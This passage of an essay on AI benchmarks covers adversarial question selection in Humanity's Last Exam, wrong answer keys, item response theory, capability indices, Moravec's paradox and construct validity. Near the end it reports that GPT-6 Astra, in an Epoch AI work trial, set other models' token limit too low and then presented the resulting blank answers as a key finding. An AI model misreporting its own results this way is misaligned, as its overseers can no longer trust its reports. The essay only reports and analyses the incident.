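More runs make the effect smaller. If *p*ᵢ is the model's chance of answering question *i* correctly, and the filter keeps only questions that the model fails *k* times in a row, the expected score on a retest is

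Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ / Σ (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ

In the example, this is about 14% after two filter runs and 4% after four.

A different model can score even higher. Suppose a second model also has a true score of 30%, but its strengths are unrelated to those of the first. Removing the questions that suited the first model doesn't affect the second, so it scores about 30% on the remaining 700. A chart of these results would rise from 0% to 21% to 30%, although both models had a true score of 30% throughout.

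The HLE consortium recognises the problem. It calls the low scores "partially by design" and warns against reading much into small differences between scores near zero. It chose not to remove the questions that models got right on the retest.

GPT-4o's score of 2.7% may be lower than blind guessing would give. About 24% of the questions are multiple choice with at least five options, so guessing on those could give a score of up to 4.8% (0.24 × 0.2), or less if some have more than five. Multiple-choice questions were included because models had picked the wrong options, so a score below chance would be unsurprising.

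The first few points of HLE's progress curve are therefore weak evidence of improvement, but selection can't explain much of the later rise. DeepSeek R1 came out days before the exam, too late to be used in the filter, and scored 8.5% on the text-only questions. Claude 4 Sonnet, which came out months later, scored 7.8%. Both scores are close to o1's 8.0%, and o1 was used in the filter, so being left out of it seems to have raised scores little. The scores above 50% in 2026 must come mostly from better models, though developers have also had access to the public questions.

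Benchmarks can go through a similar filter after release. Artificial Analysis uses a "hard subset" of the physics benchmark CritPt, which leaves out the 30 of 70 problems that seven frontier models solved in all five attempts. A model that solves those 30 and half of the remaining 40 would score 71% on the full set but 50% on the hard subset.

### How Humanity's First Exam chose its questions

Kelly and colleagues began with widely shared posts on X and Reddit that showed new models making elementary mistakes. They used public lists of failures and elementary reasoning exams to expand these into 500 trial prompts, and sorted the skills involved into 23 categories. Then they wrote new seed questions for each category, so that models could not have seen them before.

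At least one of five models had to get a seed wrong at least once in four attempts. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Reviewers also had to agree that the seed was simple to explain, that people could solve it without special knowledge, and that a frontier model's failure would look absurd, a requirement they called "Shock Value". Of the 321 seeds that qualified, fewer than half became the 136 families of the final benchmark.

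This filter is much gentler than HLE's. If all five models had the same chance *e* of getting a prompt wrong, the chance of at least one error in the 20 attempts would be

1 − (1 − *e*)²⁰

A prompt that models miss 5% of the time would have a 64% chance of passing, and one that they miss 0.1% of the time would have a 2% chance. One weak model could also be enough for a prompt to pass. If Flash-Lite missed a prompt half the time, the prompt would have a 94% chance of passing even if the other four models never failed. This helps explain how the best models can score above 96% on a benchmark built from failures.

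HLE kept questions that nearly every model got wrong, while HFE kept prompts that one model had gotten wrong once, so the gap between a model's scores on the two doesn't measure how uneven its abilities are. If Kelly and colleagues had applied HLE's rule, their seed prompts would have been far harder for models and the initial scores much lower, but people would have found the questions just as easy.

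The social media posts add their own bias, similar to the reporting bias in training text. People share a chatbot's ridiculous mistake and don't mention the hundreds of sensible replies before it. The requirement that failures look absurd strengthens this bias. It would exclude a recipe with slightly too much salt, though such a mistake might be more common and more harmful than a miscounted mug.

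SimpleBench has no published filter of this kind, but its author wrote the questions to mislead models, and BrainBench and HellaSwag also target models' weaknesses. A low score on any of these tests shows that people can find simple questions that models fail, but gives little evidence of how common such questions are.

### Wrong answers in the key

Selecting questions that models fail also lets in questions whose official answer is wrong. A model that solves such a question correctly appears to have failed it, so the question passes the filter. Suppose that 4% of the questions contributors tried had wrong official answers, and that all of these passed, along with 15% of the sound questions. The share of wrong answers among the questions that passed would then be

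0.04 / (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.15) ≈ 22%

The 4% and 15% are invented, but together they give an overall pass rate of about 18%, which is close to the real rate. An error rate that would do little harm in an ordinary exam becomes a serious problem after this kind of filter.

Expert reviewers were supposed to catch the errors, but they did not have to check a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, examined HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It estimated that published research contradicted 29% of the official answers, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. The audit combined human review with AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

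One question in the audit asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists had made at most a few atoms, each lasting about a millisecond. Chemists don't expect it to behave like a noble gas, and it may not be a gas. The question looks designed to make models fail, and FutureHouse blamed the incentives that HLE's organisers had given contributors.

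The organisers responded with their own checks. A later version of *Humanity's Last Exam* reports an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole exam and about 18% for a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. With a procedure closer to FutureHouse's, the rate for that set rose to 25%. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must agree before an answer counts as wrong. The organisers also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep revising, and FutureHouse released a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that had passed its checks.

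In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) from the Chinese company Alibaba tried to correct the whole exam by combining expert review with repeated attempts by several models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Many revisions changed only the explanation accompanying an answer, which does not affect scoring. The table shows scores on the text-only questions before and after correction. The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or official answer the researchers changed.

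| Model | All, original | All, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

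GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 points overall, which implies that these questions make up about 26% of the total. Most of the other models' gains imply the same figure. Some corrections only repaired notation or supplied missing information, so not all of these questions had wrong answers. The corrections raised every model's score, but no model overtook another, so the original exam ranked these models fairly well.

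The corrected questions were easier than the rest. Grok 4.1 Fast got 43% of them right, compared with about 24% of the others. This would be expected if many of them had passed the original filter because of an error rather than because they were difficult.

However, the researchers found the errors partly by noticing where several models contradicted the answer key, so they would probably have missed any questions on which the models and the key made the same mistake. Experts made the final decisions, but this way of finding errors could still have raised the corrected scores somewhat.

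Some of the corrections are debatable too. One question concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts tokens and another accepts or rejects them. It asked what share of tokens would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The contributor's answer was less than 1, because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, since each token's acceptance probability is

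min(1, *P*(target) / *P*(draft)) = 1

when the two probabilities are equal. Their answer is right about the algorithm, but an engineer could reasonably defend the original as a description of real hardware.

Wrong official answers also make models look more overconfident than they are, because a correct answer given with high confidence gets marked wrong. On the changed questions, the gap between GPT-5.2's stated confidence and its accuracy fell from 63 points to 28 after correction. Wrong official answers may also explain part of the overconfidence that the HLE consortium reported for earlier models.

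Errors in the key limit how high a meaningful score can go. Let *e* be the share of questions with wrong official answers, *a* a model's accuracy on the sound questions and *g* how often it matches the wrong answers. Then

score = *a*(1 − *e*) + *ge*

A model that always gives the true answer has *a* = 1 and *g* = 0, so it scores 1 − *e*. If every case of expert disagreement were an error, the limit would be about 85% for the whole exam. FutureHouse's estimate would put the limit at 71% for chemistry and biology. Claude Fable 5's score of 55.5%, reported in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity’s Last Exam*, would mean it got about 66% of the sound questions right. A model could exceed the limit only by giving wrong answers that match the answer key. It might do this because it shares the contributors' misconceptions, but a score far above 85% would more strongly suggest that it had learned the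 key.

The newest corrected version is HLE-Diamond, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI produced with help from research communities. It has 500 questions that mainly test reasoning and 500 that mainly test knowledge, and 272 of the 1,000 include an image. Artificial Analysis warns that HLE-Diamond scores are not comparable with its earlier HLE results, which covered only text. A model that can't process images has to answer the 272 image questions from their text alone. A higher score on HLE-Diamond than on HLE could come from the corrections, the different choice of questions or a better model.

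### Measuring absurd errors in ordinary use

Neither exam shows how often people get absurd answers from a model in ordinary use. That rate is

*R* = Σ *w*ᵣ*e*ᵣ

where *w*ᵣ is the share of requests that are of type *r* and *e*ᵣ is the chance of an absurd error on them. HFE measures errors on prompts that its authors chose because models sometimes fail them, and it contains no information about how often people make such requests. Suppose that one request in 100,000 asks for the time on a clock and the model fails half of these, while one in ten asks for a summary of an email and the model fails one in a thousand. The summaries would then produce 20 times as many errors as the clocks.

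Statisticians can correct an uneven sample by giving less weight to the items that were more likely to be selected, but they need to know each item's chance of selection. Those chances are unknown for HFE's seeds, because the seeds started as their authors' ideas.

To measure how often models make absurd errors in ordinary use, researchers would need a random sample of real requests. They could draw it from all the conversations with one assistant over a month, after removing personal details. If they wanted more detail on requests with pictures, they could sample those more heavily and give each one less weight in the overall results. They would have to examine the replies that users actually received, since an app may run a model at a lower reasoning effort than a benchmark does. At least two people would then judge each reply without knowing which model wrote it, using a written definition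 of an absurd error, such as one that most adults would notice at once.

*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) makes the general point that an estimate of reliability is limited by the quality of its reference answers and inputs. Random sampling addresses the inputs, but the reference answers would be harder to get right than in an exam because many requests have no single correct reply.

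Rare errors also require large samples to measure. If one reply in a thousand contains an absurd error, you need about 96,000 replies to measure the rate to within a fifth of its value.

A second model could do the first round of checking, but it would also make mistakes. If 100,000 replies contained 100 real errors and the model wrongly flagged 1% of the good replies, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms. People would therefore have to check the flagged replies and a random sample of the rest. Suppose they confirmed 60 errors among the flagged replies, then checked one in 20 of the others and found two more. Those two would represent about 40 errors, giving an estimated total of 100. Because the estimate of 40 is based on only two cases, the true total could be anywhere from about 65 to 200.

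AI companies have the conversations needed for such a study, but outside researchers have to rely on volunteers. In 2024 Wenting Zhao and colleagues released WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from people who had agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT. Such volunteers may use a chatbot differently from other people, so a rate measured on their requests would apply mainly to them.

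The error rate would also change as people learned what to avoid. Someone who has seen a chatbot misread a clock may stop sending it pictures of clocks, which would lower the error rate even if the model stayed the same. To separate changes in people's requests from changes in the model, researchers could test each new model on an old sample of requests as well as a fresh one.

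## Is a question that is hard for people hard for a model?

The word "hard" is incomplete until someone adds who has to answer. Most people can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but a pocket calculator does it instantly. The question about syllables in Psalm 104 may be routine for a handful of scholars of Hebrew pronunciation. Difficulty is a relation between a question and those who answer it, and one simple definition is

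difficulty of question *q* for group *G* = share of *G*'s attempts at *q* that fail

A question's difficulty, measured by the share of correct answers, can differ between schoolchildren, professors and GPT-5. It also depends on the test conditions, since a time limit, a calculator or a higher reasoning effort changes that share.

### Five sources of difficulty

A question can be hard because it needs rare knowledge, takes many steps, leaves a condition unstated, contains a cue that suggests a wrong answer, or depends on careful perception. The table scores these five sources of difficulty from 0 (none) to 3 (a great deal), based on rough judgement rather than measurement.

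| Source of difficulty | AIME: bases in which 17 divides 97 | HLE: tendons on a hummingbird bone | Car wash: walk or drive? | HFE: mugs without steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare knowledge | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Number of steps | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unstated conditions | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Misleading cues | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Perception | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The AIME problem requires some knowledge of number bases and a short chain of algebra. The hummingbird question requires a fact that few people apart from specialists in bird anatomy have come across. The car wash question leaves out that the car has to come along, and the short distance suggests walking. In the picture of the mugs, the solver has to decide which mugs count as at the front, but the main task is to see the steam.

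Adding up each column would make the car wash question the hardest of the four, with a total of 7 against 3 for the AIME problem. For people that is plainly wrong. The sources need weights, and the weights depend on who is answering:

difficulty for *G* ≈ Σ (weight of the source for *G*) × (score of the question on that source)

Rare knowledge and long calculations make a question hard for people because they take years of study and sustained concentration. Unstated conditions and perception usually add little difficulty, since people have lived among cars and mugs all their lives. A model has learned from far more specialist text than anyone could read, and it can write out hundreds of steps without fatigue. Rare knowledge and long calculations therefore add little difficulty for a model, while pictures and unstated conditions make questions harder for it than they do for people.

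### Ability and difficulty on a single scale

Item response theory is a statistical method from educational testing. Epoch AI explains that it allows comparisons between students who have taken different exams. In its standard form, the chance of a correct answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the ability of the person or model and *b* is the difficulty of the question, measured on the same scale. When the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The discrimination, *a*, controls how quickly that chance rises with ability. If *θ* is two units above *b*, the chance is 88% when *a* = 1 but only 73% when *a* = 0.5.

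The formula is easier to work with in terms of odds:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a*(*θ* − *b*)

Suppose an AIME problem and the car wash question have the same *a*. Subtracting one equation from the other removes *θ*:

log-odds(AIME) − log-odds(car wash) = *a*(*b*(car wash) − *b*(AIME))

The right-hand side is the same for everyone, so everyone must find the same question harder. Real answers break this rule. About 70% of people chose driving to the car wash, and so did GPT-5 in seven of ten runs. GPT-5 also solved about 95% of the 2025 AIME problems. Suppose that 10% of adults could solve a typical one. Then the left-hand side is

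adults: ln(0.10/0.90) − ln(0.70/0.30) ≈ −3.0

GPT-5: ln(0.95/0.05) − ln(0.70/0.30) ≈ +2.1

The car wash question must have the lower difficulty to fit the adults' answers but the higher difficulty to fit GPT-5's, so no pair of difficulties fits both. The 10% is a guess, but the conflict remains for any figure below 70%.

If *a* can differ between questions, their curves can cross, and a weak solver and a strong one may then find different questions harder. Even then, adults and GPT-5 must have the same *θ* because they did equally well on the car wash question, so the formula gives them the same chance on the AIME problem. More generally, as long as *a* is positive, whoever does better on one question must do better on all of them. People read clocks far more accurately than GPT-5.4 but would do much worse on AIME, so describing both takes more than one kind of ability.

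### What a merged score keeps and discards

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same formula to whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out the approach, and Epoch AI now uses it to merge scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and *α* its slope. A statistical procedure estimates all three from the scores alone. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

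The benchmarks WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles) both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, so a model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models well when their capability is near its difficulty, but it can't distinguish among models far above that level or among models far below it.

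A single number summarizes a model's ability fairly well because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and the correlation was nearly as high for benchmarks from different fields (0.68) as for those from the same field (0.79). In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one weighted sum of scores accounts for about half the variation between models. SimpleBench has a weight of 0.27 in that sum, and a mock AIME has 0.28. Models that are better at contest mathematics are usually better at trick questions too, though there are exceptions such as o3-mini.

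Newer models are better at almost everything, so scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly whether or not one underlying ability drives them. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. Either models have a single general ability, or developers work on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

The index keeps only the general level and discards the rest. The largest pattern it discards is the "Claudiness" of the title, a tendency to do well at long tasks with tools but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Older Claude models showed this tendency most strongly and GPT-5 showed it least. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude's advantage in software persisted in May 2026, while its gap in mathematics may have been closing. Separate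 indices for these fields recover some of the lost detail, but according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, they reuse the benchmark difficulties from the general index.

The ECI also doesn't reveal weaknesses that all models share. If every model reads clocks badly, a clock benchmark gets a high difficulty rating and no model's index falls relative to the others. The ADeLe Team, which favours a different method, makes a similar point about statistical searches for underlying abilities. These searches can't find an ability that nearly all models of a generation lack, because it explains none of the differences between them. The ECI measures difficulty only for the models that Epoch AI has included, so it contains no information about what people find hard.

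*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, added nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, to the models in the index. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI but near chance on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and many models do the reverse. To fit everyone on one scale, the lab had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy. It then put those benchmarks back and estimated four abilities for each person or model instead of one.

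In the four-ability version, the best models of summer 2026 were above every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average adult but not the experts. The puzzle result is shaky. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and had to add assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average adults at everything. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs reached a different solution, which put the best models below the average adult.

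### Human difficulty as a guide to models' errors

People's sense of difficulty is still some guide to where a model will fail. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting information. Each question had a difficulty score from 0 to 100, the estimated percentage of people who would fail it. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, "ngiotuq" 50, and a 16-letter anagram 97.

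Nearly all the models made more errors as the questions got harder for people, but they also got easy questions wrong. No LLaMA model got 60% right at the easiest level of any task, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on medium and hard questions. The one clear exception was GPT-4 on science questions, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Newer models were also less likely to decline to answer. Instead, they gave plausible wrong answers more often, and people checking the output frequently accepted them.

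These models are now several generations old, and the study included none trained to reason at length. Later models make far fewer mistakes on easy questions, but GPT-6.2 Astra still gets about 2% of single answers wrong on the elementary prompts of Humanity's First Exam.

The 2024 study compared easy and hard versions of the same task. Longer anagrams are harder for both people and models because they have more letters to rearrange. This agreement doesn't extend to comparisons between different tasks, such as an anagram and a chemistry question. A model's errors can therefore closely match what people find hard within arithmetic and within clock reading, even though the model does well at hard arithmetic and badly at easy clocks.

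Even within one subject, difficulty for people and difficulty for models can be only modestly correlated. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* compared how hard the same text-only questions were for students and for models. The correlation was 0.32 for 3,227 questions from one stage of the exam and 0.33 for 3,244 from the other. Squaring these figures suggests that the students' results account for only about a tenth of the variation in difficulty for models. The true correlation may be somewhat higher, because good models miss few questions, so their errors give only a coarse measure of difficulty.

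### Scales for separate demands

Researchers can measure each of a question's demands separately instead of giving the question one difficulty. Lexin Zhou, who led the 2024 study, did this with a larger team in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a method called ADeLe. *Nature* published the final version in April 2026.

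ADeLe has 18 scales that run from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and identifying relevant information. Five cover areas of knowledge, including everyday knowledge. The last two measure how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person to answer. A separate measure covers how hard the answer is to guess. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks using written instructions for each scale, and its ratings agreed well with those of five of the researchers.

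The team then ran 15 models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions that make no higher demand on any other scale. For example, Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. Because a model has a separate ability on each of the 18 scales, an AIME problem can be easier for it than the car wash question, even though the AIME problem is harder for people.

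As a rule of thumb, Zhou and colleagues put a question at level *l* if about one person in 10^(*l* − 1) could answer it, so level 3 means about one in a hundred. They didn't check these proportions on real people, and one of their examples fits badly. In it, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and doesn't see Anne move it to a box. By about the age of five, most children can correctly say where Sally will look for the marble. Yet Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question may be level 4 for understanding other minds, which should mean that only about one person in a thousand could answer it.

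The scales do help explain puzzling scores. On three sets of questions that supposedly all test mathematical reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek R1's output scored 90.5% (GSM8K), 61.8% (the easy part of OlymMATH) and 13.3% (the hard part of OlymMATH). The model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question demands at most level 2, while a hard OlymMATH question demands about 4 and sometimes 5. GPQA demands lower levels of reasoning than easy OlymMATH, but the model scored slightly lower on it, at 59.1%, because it also requires specialist scientific knowledge.

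Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict from a question's ratings whether a given model would answer it correctly. They measured how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect predictions would score 1. The program averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A fine-tuned language model given the question text instead of the ratings did as well on familiar tasks, but scored 0.79 on new tasks and much lower on new benchmarks.

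In these results, the figure for GPT-4o was 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones, and neither is a percentage of correct forecasts. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, therefore appears to be mistaken when it describes the results as about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o.

A more serious limitation is that the method can underrate how hard simple questions are for models. About 70% of people get the car wash question right, so by the rule of thumb it belongs at around level 1 on every scale. A model with abilities of 3 or 4 should then answer it easily, but most of the models Opper tested did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went wrong in identifying the relevant information, and ADeLe has a scale for that. But if the level depends on how few people succeed, that scale will give the question a low rating even when it is unusually hard for models.

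The first version also covers only text, so it can't explain misread mugs or clocks, and it contains very few questions at level 5 or above. The strongest of the 15 models was o1. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that AI has advanced quickly since then and has invited other researchers to help build newer versions. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends the method from models' capabilities to their propensities, meaning what they tend to do. That may suit the car wash failures better, since advising people to walk short distances looks more like a tendency than a lack of ability.

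### Moravec's paradox

The idea that what is hard for people is easy for machines is much older than language models. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but difficult or impossible to make them perceive and move as well as a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

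Moravec used evolution to explain why sensing and moving feel easier to people than abstract thought. Animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made their brains extremely good at both. People therefore see and walk without noticing how much work their brains are doing. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people are still bad at it, and it feels hard even when it requires little computation.

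The argument gives a good reason not to judge a task's difficulty for a machine by how hard it feels to a person. But it implies that machines will struggle with perception only if we also assume that whatever took evolution a long time also takes engineers a long time. Engineers don't have to repeat the steps evolution took, and a language model learns both algebra and vision from data.

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the claim systematically. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing noughts and crosses or judging how bright a picture is. Others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or hit songs. AI researchers pay little attention to either kind, because the easy tasks are dull and the hard ones seem hopeless. They concentrate on tasks that people can do and machines can't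 yet, or that machines do much better than people.

Moravec's paradox could arise simply because researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines or hard for both. In a set of 400 tasks, 100 might be easy for both, 100 hard for both, 100 hard only for people and 100 hard only for machines. Across all 400, whether a task is hard for people doesn't predict whether it is hard for machines. But if researchers consider only the 200 tasks on which people and machines differ, every task is hard for one and easy for the other, so the correlation is perfectly negative. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* similarly attributes the paradox to which tasks come to mind most readily. It also distinguishes Moravec's claim about perception and movement from the looser modern version, in which anything hard for people is easy for computers and vice versa.

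Narayanan doubts the evolutionary explanation too. Abstract reasoning may depend on the abilities that evolved earlier, so machines may not be able to acquire it separately. The reasoning programs that Moravec admired worked only in narrow settings with fixed rules, while reasoning about the wider world requires common sense. Narayanan considered reasoning in open-ended fields such as law and science still largely unsolved. The proofs that models produced later in 2026 weaken that claim for mathematics, but mathematics, unlike law, has fixed rules and proofs that software can check.

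Within the tasks of the 2024 study and the German medical exams, models did worse on the questions that people find harder. The available measurements therefore count against the looser version of the paradox, which implies that models generally do better on such questions.

Moravec's narrower claim about perception has more support, including the large gap between people and models on ActiveVision. But perceptual tasks don't necessarily stay hard for machines. Recognising objects in photographs was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning suddenly improved results around 2012. Clock reading may be following the same path, since the best reported score on ClockBench rose almost fourfold between 2025 and 2026.

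## What can be inferred from a high score or an absurd mistake?

People and models find different questions hard, so the same test result can mean different things for each. Some people overlook this and treat a high exam score as proof that a model reasons well in general, while others treat one ridiculous answer as proof that it understands nothing.

The argument from a high score has two premises:

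1. The model solves nearly every AIME problem.
2. Anyone who can do that reasons well in general.

It concludes that the model reasons well in general. The argument from an absurd mistake has the same structure:

1. The model tells someone to walk to the car wash to get a car washed.
2. Anyone who gives that advice lacks a basic understanding of the situation.

One argument infers from a high score on a hard exam that a model understands what it is doing, and another infers from an absurd mistake that it lacks basic understanding. Both arguments apply to GPT-5, which solved about 95% of the 2025 AIME problems but, in three of ten runs, recommended walking to a car wash to get a car washed. The two conclusions can hardly both be true, so at least one of the inferences must be wrong for GPT-5.

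Both second premises come from experience with people, whose abilities tend to be correlated. A teenager who does well at AIME can almost certainly work out how to get a car washed, and an adult who really couldn't work that out would be unlikely to do well at AIME. But the premise about the car wash is doubtful even for people, because more than a quarter of the 10,000 people Rapidata asked chose walking.

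### Do abilities go together?

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects had little in common. Later researchers have found the same pattern in nearly every large set of mental tests. This is why a person's score on one test is some guide to their other abilities.

Models show a similar pattern, with a median rank correlation of 0.73 between the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index. But a rank correlation measures how similarly two benchmarks order the models, not how well the models do. Suppose three models score 50%, 70% and 90% on contest mathematics and 10%, 20% and 30% on reading clocks. The correlation is perfect, yet the best model reads clocks far worse than a child who can't do any of the mathematics. A high mathematics score is a reason to expect a model to read clocks better than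 other models do. The argument from a high score concludes that the model does well by human standards, which the correlation doesn't show.

Even the ranking of models can change from one field to another. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software index, where the older Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 167.

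The argument from an absurd mistake has a further problem, which is how the mistake came to light. By Bayes' rule, a mistake changes the odds that a model lacks some ability like this:

odds after = odds before × *P*(mistake | lacks the ability) / *P*(mistake | has the ability)

Suppose a model without the ability gets a certain kind of question wrong 60% of the time, and a model with it 2% of the time. If a researcher picks one question in advance and the model gets it wrong, the odds that it lacks the ability rise by a factor of 30. But most people hear of such mistakes because somebody posted one. If users ask 500 questions of this kind, even the better model has a 99.996% chance of at least one mistake:

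1 − 0.98⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99996

Whether a model fails simple questions often or rarely, someone will have a mistake to post, so the post is almost no evidence of how often the model fails. It does disprove the claim that the model always gets such questions right, which matters to anyone who was relying on that.

### Construct validity and the bar exam

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) illustrates this with the bar exam, which American law graduates have to pass before they can practise. A person's high mark is a good reason to expect a competent lawyer, because the knowledge and reasoning needed for the exam carry over to the job. A model's high mark shows that it can produce correct-looking answers to legal questions, but not that it can counsel a nervous client or use professional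 judgement when a case is unclear.

The bar exam doesn't have to test everything a lawyer does, because people who pass have usually spent years in law school and a lifetime dealing with others. Examiners can assume, for instance, that a candidate will remember what a client said last week. A language model can pass without that experience or those abilities, so the same score supports a much narrower conclusion about what it can do.

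Comparing a model's score with people's scores can also mislead. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. Eric Martínez re-examined the claim and found that the figure seemed to be based on a sitting where many candidates had already failed once. Compared with first-time takers, he put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays, the part most like a lawyer's written work.

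According to the HLE consortium, a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence". Riemer and Peter quote this passage, but they also claim that for AI such a test measures "only performance on the test itself". That claim is too strong, because scores on one benchmark help predict scores on another, and models trained for contest mathematics have contributed to new proofs.

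Many benchmarks come with little evidence of what they measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. When comparing results, 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty, and 32.4% compared models with a human baseline. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

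These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), probably because it's often unclear whether a paper's remarks count as evidence of validity. The review also doesn't cover most of the benchmarks that test current frontier models, because they came out later.

Bean and colleagues give AIME as one example. Contestants can't use calculators, so the organisers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A benchmark that reuses these problems therefore can't show how well a model handles larger numbers. AIME may still be a good test of whether a model can find a clever method, but its validity is limited even within mathematics.

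### Real work at Epoch AI

One way to check what a high score means is to see whether it predicts success at work. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of its capabilities index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

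An earlier round in October had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data tools and research planning. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about the same background information as a new employee, then had one attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that the models may have met mainly the easier requirements, so the score doesn't mean they are 65% of the way to doing the job.

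While running a small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. This looks a lot like a failure of common sense, because a teacher who found a fifth of the exam papers blank would ask whether the pupils had run out of time before concluding that they knew nothing.

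Other failures had little to do with common sense. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to learn from, but when asked for one in the same style, it crammed in so much information that the chart was hard to read. An Epoch AI designer produced a clean, simple one. The models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at tasks that required judgement. Exam questions are also clearly defined, so exam scores may predict success at the first kind of task much better than at the second.

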